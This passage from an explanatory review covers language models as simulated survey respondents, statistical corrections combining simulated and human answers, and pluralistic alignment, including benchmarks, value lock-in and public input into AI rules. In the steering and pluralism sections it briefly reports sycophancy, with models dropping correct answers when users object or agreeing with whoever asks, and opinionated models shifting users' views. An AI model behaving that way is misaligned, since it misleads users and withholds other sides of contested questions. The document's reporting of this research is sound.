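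$$\text{estimate} = \bar f_{\text{large}} + \big(\bar Y_{\text{interviewed}} - \bar f_{\text{interviewed}}\big),$$

where $\bar f_{\text{large}}$ is the model's average prediction for the larger group, $\bar Y_{\text{interviewed}}$ is the average real answer of the people interviewed, and $\bar f_{\text{interviewed}}$ is the model's average prediction for those same people. The first part is the simulated mean, and the second is the average difference between the humans and the model.

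For example, suppose 55% of 500 interviewed people support a policy. The model predicts 63% for those people and 62% for the whole population. It overestimates support among the interviewees by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%. This is one point below the interview figure because the model predicts slightly more support among the interviewees than in the population. The model's 8-point bias cancels out, and the correction uses only the difference it predicts between the sample and the population.

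This works well only if the model can tell people apart. Otherwise, it may add more noise than information. If simulated answers vary as much as real ones and correlate with them at 0.2, the difference between the two has a variance 1.6 times that of the real answers, and the correction makes the estimate less precise. A newer version, described in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), therefore multiplies the model's answers by a weight $\lambda$. With unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is

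$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{Var}(Y - \lambda f),$$

where $Y$ is a person's real answer and $f$ is the model's prediction of it. This is smallest when $\lambda = \operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)/\operatorname{Var}(f)$. The minimum is $(1-r^2)\operatorname{Var}(Y)/n$, where $r$ is the correlation between simulated and real answers. The human sample is then worth $n/(1-r^2)$ people. Turned around, this gives the rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), that the number of interviews needed falls by about $r^2 \times 100$ per cent.

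| Correlation $r$ | What 1,000 interviews are worth | Interviews needed for the precision of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 960 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 | 750 |
| 0.8 | 2,778 | 360 |

The savings are large only at correlations that simulations of individuals rarely reach. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, for example, averaged about 0.20. At that level, an unlimited supply of simulated answers would increase the effective human sample by only about 4%. The narrow spread of the model's answers does little harm here, because the weight $\lambda$ can widen it.

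Wei and Zhu tested the correction on 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on opinions and one on health, using census data on more than three million people as the larger group. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers increased the effective sample size by about 7 to 12%, on average, when estimating means. The best language models, which included small commercial ones such as GPT-5-mini, increased it by less than 3%. Wei and Zhu's basic formula gives the predictions full weight, so tuning the weight might have improved the results somewhat. The benefit was usually smaller for estimates of relationships, such as that between education and health, than for means.

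Language models may be more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to train a conventional model on. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health with a correlation of 0.44, about as good as a conventional model trained on 1,000 people's answers. Weighted optimally, its predictions would increase the effective sample size by about 24%. But people's health depends a good deal on age and income, and most opinions are harder to predict from such facts.

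### Distant cultures and the past

The correction requires interviews with people from the population in question. Wei and Zhu point out that it doesn't repair a biased human sample, so if poor people refuse to take part, simulated answers won't make up for their absence. With very few interviews, the correction becomes unreliable. A national sample may also contain too few members of a minority to correct the errors about that group.

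For other countries, the correction can therefore remove a bias without saving much work. If Wang's median correlation within countries, at most 0.028, is typical for Bulgaria, a thousand interviews with Bulgarians plus any number of simulated ones would be about as informative as 1,001 interviews alone. Wang's models were very small, and larger or better ones may improve on this, but almost all the information would still come from the interviews unless the correlation were much higher.

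Small societies are an even harder case. Suppose an anthropologist can interview only 40 members of a group of herders. On a question that divides them evenly, the margin of error is about 15 points. A model whose predictions correlated with their answers at 0.5, which would be remarkably good, would reduce the margin to about 13 points. Forty interviews also provide very little data for estimating the weight and the correction.

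A survey designer could at least assign more of the available interviews to the questions that most need human data. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes a way to predict these questions from past pairs of human and simulated answers. But few such pairs exist for populations that have rarely been surveyed.

For people who lived before polling, $n$ is zero, so the second part of the formula, the correction, disappears. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) defines the method as requiring some real outcomes. Simulating more Victorians would make the estimate look more precise without removing its error. Using a correction calculated from living people would assume that the model makes the same errors about the 1880s as about the present, but its errors aren't that stable. In the 2026 midterm elections alone, two sets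 of simulated voters leaned in opposite directions. Retrodiction avoids the problem only for years from which some survey answers survive.

The correction could still help historians who study texts. For example, a model could classify 100,000 newspaper articles as for or against votes for women, and a historian could read a random 500 of them to correct the total. This would give a sound estimate of what the newspapers printed, though not of what their readers believed.

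### When to use simulated respondents

Hullman and colleagues consider simulations useful for exploring ideas, such as finding a confusing question, choosing between possible experiments or getting a first indication of an effect. To confirm a fact about people, researchers need human participants, whose answers they can combine with simulated ones through a statistical correction. One reason for this caution is a large replication project by Cui and colleagues, in which models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in humans. Relying on simulations alone could therefore lead to many false discoveries. Some researchers have proposed simulating elites, small minorities or people from the past because real answers are hard or impossible to get. By the same standard, these simulations can only suggest hypotheses.

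*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers more detailed rules for political parties that want to simulate focus groups (small, guided discussions with voters). The rules always require a discussion among real people when a party wants to learn how people form their views by talking to each other. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift away from their assigned characters and leave out minority views.

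They are more permissive when a party only wants to compare messages. They accept invented personas for internal brainstorming. If the results will affect reversible decisions, such as how to allocate staff, the personas should be based on data about real voters. For paid advertising or voter targeting, where mistakes can spread widely, real people must help calibrate the simulation. Even then, the party may use it to choose which message to test, but not which one to use. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, a podcast interview with Karpas (2026), Novelli says that a decision to join a political alliance, for example, shouldn't rest on simulated voters.

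These rules are sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether parties that follow them make better decisions. The rules also rank simulations partly by how much real data went into them, which is an unreliable guide to accuracy, as Peng and colleagues found with their twins. A party would learn more by checking the simulation against a few dozen real voters on the kind of question it wants to ask.

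Some risks remain even if each simulation is used carefully. Novelli and colleagues warn that a faction within a party could run simulations until one supports its position, which is much easier when each takes an hour instead of weeks. They also worry that parties will gradually lose the skill of interviewing voters and interpreting what they say. Such a party would struggle to run a good focus group when an important decision required one, and would no longer have the human answers needed to check its simulations.

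## What do the failures mean for representing many people's values?

A political party can correct a simulation's mistakes about voters by asking the voters themselves, but there is no such routine check on a chatbot that answers contested questions for the public. Its developers must also decide whose values its answers should reflect. Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for making a system reflect many people's differing values instead of an average of them. Whether this requires a model to simulate people well depends on how it is meant to handle their disagreements.

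### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Steerable pluralism means faithfully taking on a particular perspective on request. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does.

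Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three kinds of pluralism to whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. A model that gives one of these answers at a time, in those proportions, has perfect distributional pluralism, but each person who asks hears only one view. A model that always explains all three answers has Overton pluralism, but its response never varies, so it can't match the proportions. Either model could still fail at steering, for example by ignoring a request to prioritize access for people with limited mobility. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may not be able to achieve all three kinds of pluralism.

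Tuning may even replace one kind of pluralism with another. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that tuned models tend to combine in one long answer information that the base model would have spread over several. Some of the variety that tuning removes across answers could therefore reappear within each one, which helps a user who wants an overview but not a researcher who wants to simulate a population.

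A model can also match the distribution of answers for a whole population while misrepresenting groups within it, as happened in some synthetic polls. In an extreme example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups are 80% and 20% in favour, and a model that swaps their views still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right.

### How well models do on each

For Overton pluralism, the best evidence comes from people who judged whether a model's answer represented them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had about 1,200 Americans write down their views, vote on one another's statements and rate answers from eight models. Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as a viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the people in that group rated its answer at least 4 out of 5, on average, for representing their perspective.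 The score for one question is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of viewpoints covered}}{\text{number of viewpoints found}}.$$

Averaged over 60 questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. The best answers from all eight together covered only 0.69 of the viewpoints. On gun control, seven models covered none of the six viewpoints, not even the majority view that laws should be stricter. The eighth, OpenAI's o4-mini, covered two.

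The score is harsh, though, because it counts a viewpoint with one or two supporters as much as one with thirty. Only about 60 people answered each question, yet the software found 19 viewpoints on firing government workers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 37% of these, but 76% of participants held one of the viewpoints it covered. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted each viewpoint by how many people held it, the average score across all questions rose to 0.48.

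They also estimated scores for three models from the second half of 2025 on 15 political questions: 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. These estimates are simulations, because Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted how each participant would have rated the new answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on the five-point scale, hardly better than using the average of the person's other ratings (0.70). The predictions also overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage by 0.10, so small differences between the new models mean little.

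Developers can train a model to cover more of the views people hold. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model trained this way covered more views than either prompting or an earlier multi-model system did. But software scored the coverage, so it isn't clear that the people who hold those views would feel represented.

On steering, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, adapted four small open models to 13 American groups. The table shows how often a model chose its own group's most common answer, or another group's, on questions where the two differed:

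| Method | Own group's answer | Another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| One-line persona prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Training to imitate answers that fit the group | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| Preference training on the same data | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The persona prompt made almost no difference. Preference training helped every group, but not equally. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled that gap. It also changed the models' behavior on unrelated tasks, such as how readily they dropped a correct answer when a user objected, and these changes differed by group. The score counts only each group's most common answer, so even a perfect score would miss the disagreement within each group.

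Larger models can follow a stated preference if someone picks out the relevant one. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test with artificial user profiles, the best models chose the response that suited a user more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant preferences, but less than 75% of the time when given the full profile. Guessing would be right half the time. Models also differ in how far they shift towards or away from a value when asked to. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that Claude-4 and Phi-4 shifted less than GPT-4.1. Some resistance may be desirable, since Sorensen and colleagues would not want a model to adopt some attitudes, such as hatred.

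The synthetic polls in earlier sections all test distributional pluralism. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) improves on an earlier method by generating personas and their perspectives before estimating a group's answers. On four open models, this reduced the divergence from real opinion by 8.4 to 26.4%, without training on survey results. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that such measurements can change greatly when researchers reword a question or allow free-form answers.

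Most of this work concerns steering and proportions. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that specified both a kind of pluralism and a real population for comparison. None tested whether a model presents the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. These studies would therefore not have detected a model that gave both Americans and Nigerians a balanced overview of American views.

### Must a model imitate people to represent them?

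One argument for taking failed simulations seriously is that a model can't give fair weight to views it gets wrong. Poole-Dayan and colleagues come close to this position when they warn that models which misrepresent or erase viewpoints may distort public debate and marginalise communities. Suppose a city uses a model to draft its transport policy, and the model describes all disabled residents as favouring car-free streets. The draft will overlook disabled residents who need a car to reach the shops.

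Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think that matching people's preferences is the wrong aim. They point out that most people in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated, so a model that reproduced public belief would be wrong too. Where bribery is normal, a model that followed local preferences would help people arrange bribes. They would instead train models to be competent within limits of accuracy, honesty and respect for the law, and let them adapt to different values only within those limits.

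The drawback of matching a population's proportions of opinion is clearest when a model gives advice. A simulated survey of Kenyans should include those who think a man may sometimes beat his wife, but an adviser should not tell the same share of its users that he may. Sorensen and colleagues concede that distributional pluralism repeats common opinions even when they are harmful, and suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers. Kazeev and Phan reply that such limits should come first and that pluralism researchers too often treat them as secondary.

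Somebody still has to choose the limits. Like Kazeev and Phan, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) reject preference matching, but they want everyone with a stake in AI to negotiate its standards. Kazeev and Phan object that participants with harmful values could use the negotiation to get those values endorsed. That risk is real, but leaving the choice to developers carries a similar one, because developers have values too. Kazeev and Phan count democratic legitimacy and cultural bias among the credible objections to their own proposal.

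The two sides are closer than they first appear. Kazeev and Phan allow for legitimate disagreements about values, and car-free streets are a good example. Accuracy and honesty don't determine how much a safer street is worth compared with easier access by car. A model advising the city on this needs information about what residents want, even if its developers accept all of Kazeev and Phan's limits.

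But models can often estimate a group's opinions better than they can play its members, as the studies by Gong, Grief-Albert and their colleagues showed. Bad role-play is therefore weak evidence that a model can't describe a group's views fairly, while bad estimates are much stronger evidence. Ratto found that leading models' descriptions of American groups were less accurate than the national average, so a city shouldn't rely on these models to learn what those groups want.

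Even perfect estimates don't determine how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Sorensen and colleagues suggest making that choice explicit with a simulated jury. If $j_i$ is how much juror $i$ values an outcome, they combine the $n$ jurors' values as

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + j_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

where a higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the people who do worst. (At $\alpha = 1$ the formula becomes the geometric mean.) Suppose three residents value one street plan at 9, 9 and 1, and another at 6 each. With $\alpha = 0$, which is a plain average, the first plan wins by 6.33 to 6. With $\alpha = 1$ it loses by 4.33 to 6. A better simulation of the residents would not help to choose between these rules.

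*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises a different objection, that pluralism isn't mainly a property of a model's answers taken together. If 60% of users support a policy, 40% oppose it, and a model agrees with whoever is asking, its answers match the overall split perfectly, but no user hears the other side. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the range of claims that real people had made, and found that the answers covered fewer of those claims once a user revealed a belief. A good adviser would tell supporters of car-free streets about the concerns of neighbours who oppose them.

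### Should a system represent the values of 1850?

Historians have good reasons to want a model that reproduces the prejudices of 1850, provided its users know what it is. Letting those values influence advice to living people is much harder to defend. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values change should give some weight to past and expected future values as well as present ones. His argument is hard to extend to whole societies, because the people of 1850 are not earlier versions of anyone alive today. There is also no representative sample of their opinions, because surviving texts leave out most of the population.

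Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if a significant part of the population agrees with it. By that definition, a defence of slavery would have been a reasonable answer in the United States in 1850, and an Overton-pluralistic chatbot would have presented it respectfully beside the case for abolition. Today's models may likewise present views as reasonable that people will later reject, or leave out views that people will later accept.

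Some researchers worry that AI could make such mistakes last longer, a danger they call value lock-in. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study it with a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal assistant. Let $V$ be a person's values, $M$ the assistant's record of them, and $E$ the values that would suit current conditions. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, their equations are

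$$V_{t+1} = V_t + w(E_t - V_t) + \alpha(M_t - V_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t.$$

Here $w$ is how quickly people learn from experience, $\alpha$ now stands for how strongly the assistant pulls them towards its record, and $\lambda$ is how quickly it updates that record. If conditions change by a steady amount $v$ at each step, the assistant's record settles at a distance $v/\lambda$ behind the person. Substituting this into the first equation gives the distance between people's values and the conditions they live in:

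$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a record that updates quickly ($\lambda = 0.5$), people are only 20% further behind than they would be without an assistant. With a record that hardly updates ($\lambda = 0.01$), they are eleven times as far behind as they would be without one, and if the record never updates, the gap keeps growing. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people's values change.

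The result depends on large assumptions. The equations treat some set of values as the best fit for each period, so every delay counts as a loss, but a delay would be welcome if a society were drifting towards cruelty. The model also isn't fitted to data on real users. Its central assumption has some support from a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), which found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looked for a wider effect in records of real conversations with chatbots. It found that the diversity of concepts fell around the release of new model versions, which it describes as partial support. Other changes at the same time, such as in who used the chatbots or what they used them for, might also explain the fall.

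In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to use history to counter lock-in. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 separately on text from each of nine centuries. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of those centuries. The researchers used 5,104 questions to measure each model's values on 19 scales.

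An alignment method then works through the centuries in order. One test measures how closely it follows each century's values, and another measures how well it anticipates later ones. In a third, the AI also influences the simulated people, and the test checks whether they still move towards the values that came later. Qiu and colleagues compared methods that retrain on the latest preferences with methods that continue the trend. In the simplest case, if support for a practice fell from 80% to 60% in one century, continuing the trend would mean training towards 40% for the next.

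Continuing the trend in values had no clear advantage over keeping up with current values. In the test of anticipating later values, the best scores with one common training method were 31.7 for keeping up and 31.3 for continuing the trend. With another method, continuing the trend scored higher, 29.5 to 23.3. In the test with mutual influence, the best scores were almost equal (39.0 and 38.6). Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

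The simulated people are also not strictly historical. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, so the models may predict abolition because their training data described it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends in values only weakly and that the texts lack cultural diversity (more than 99% of the documents are in English). The scoring counts any movement towards later values as progress, so it would count a century of moral decline as an improvement. Continuing a trend would also fail when a country's values reverse direction, and the models that Daryani and colleagues tested mostly missed such reversals.

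Studying the past can show how confidently people held views that their descendants rejected, and it lets researchers test methods for keeping up with changing values. It can't show which of today's values are mistaken. Even for living people, it may be unclear whether a change is an improvement. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral judgements differ from one occasion to the next, and whether AI should follow their earlier or later judgement. If someone has reconsidered, following the later judgement seems right, but if they were merely tired or careless, there is no particular reason to prefer either.

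### Has a simulated group had its say?

Even a perfect election forecast doesn't put anyone in office. Voters have authority over the result because they cast the votes, and a forecast doesn't change that. Similarly, if a city simulates its disabled residents and gets their average opinion exactly right, those residents still haven't agreed to anything. They had no chance to reject the question, suggest a better plan or change their minds after hearing from a neighbour, and they can't hold the simulation to account if it was wrong.

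When people speak for themselves, they can add viewpoints that a question leaves out. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, the gun control question offered a choice between stricter laws and broad gun rights, but the participants' own statements and votes produced six viewpoints. A simulation limited to the two options would have predicted, at best, how people divide between options they didn't write.

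The best reply is that many groups would otherwise have no influence. A city council that never consults homeless people might consider their needs if a model described their likely concerns. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a simulated jury could deliberately give more weight to people who suffer harassment online, though they would prefer that humans check the results. This use is reasonable when the alternative really is to ignore the group.

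However, there is usually the least data on the groups that nobody consults, so a council could hardly tell whether the description was accurate. Because a simulation is cheap, the council might also use it as a reason never to ask the people themselves. It would be more useful as a list of concerns to discuss with people at a homeless shelter. The dead can't be consulted this way, so a simulation of them can inform a decision but can't give their consent to it.

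### Asking real people instead

PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues, is one of several projects that have collected people's views on how AI should behave. It records how 1,500 people in 75 countries rated their conversations with 21 language models. That is an unusually wide range of countries, but an average of 20 people per country is far too few to estimate what a nation thinks. The dataset is more useful for finding out what people want to discuss. Poole-Dayan and colleagues took 45 of their 60 questions from it, on subjects such as religion, family and work. Most models covered more viewpoints on these than on the political questions.

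Other projects let the public help write a model's rules. In Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues had about a thousand Americans propose and vote on principles, then trained a model to follow the resulting principles. This gives participants more influence than rating answers does, because they can raise issues the developers hadn't considered. But a rule that most people support may still leave a minority's views out of the model's answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that nobody had directly tested whether the method makes a model represent more viewpoints.

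Who takes part also matters. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), which combines public input with expert knowledge, recruited Americans online to match the population by age, gender and party. But 31% of the sample was Protestant, compared with 46% of the public, and 1% had no more than a middle-school education, compared with 10% of the public. Participants were also more optimistic about AI than Americans in general. This bias is a concern because the group was helping to decide how AI should behave.

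Consulting people directly doesn't settle their disagreements either. *LIVS* (2025) asked local communities to compare images of public spaces on several criteria, such as how inclusive they looked, to train an image generator on their choices. Participants rated about half of the comparisons neutral. *LIVS* attributes this to lasting tensions that no single trained model can fully resolve, but some participants may have seen little difference between the two images. The developers could ask participants why they chose neutral.
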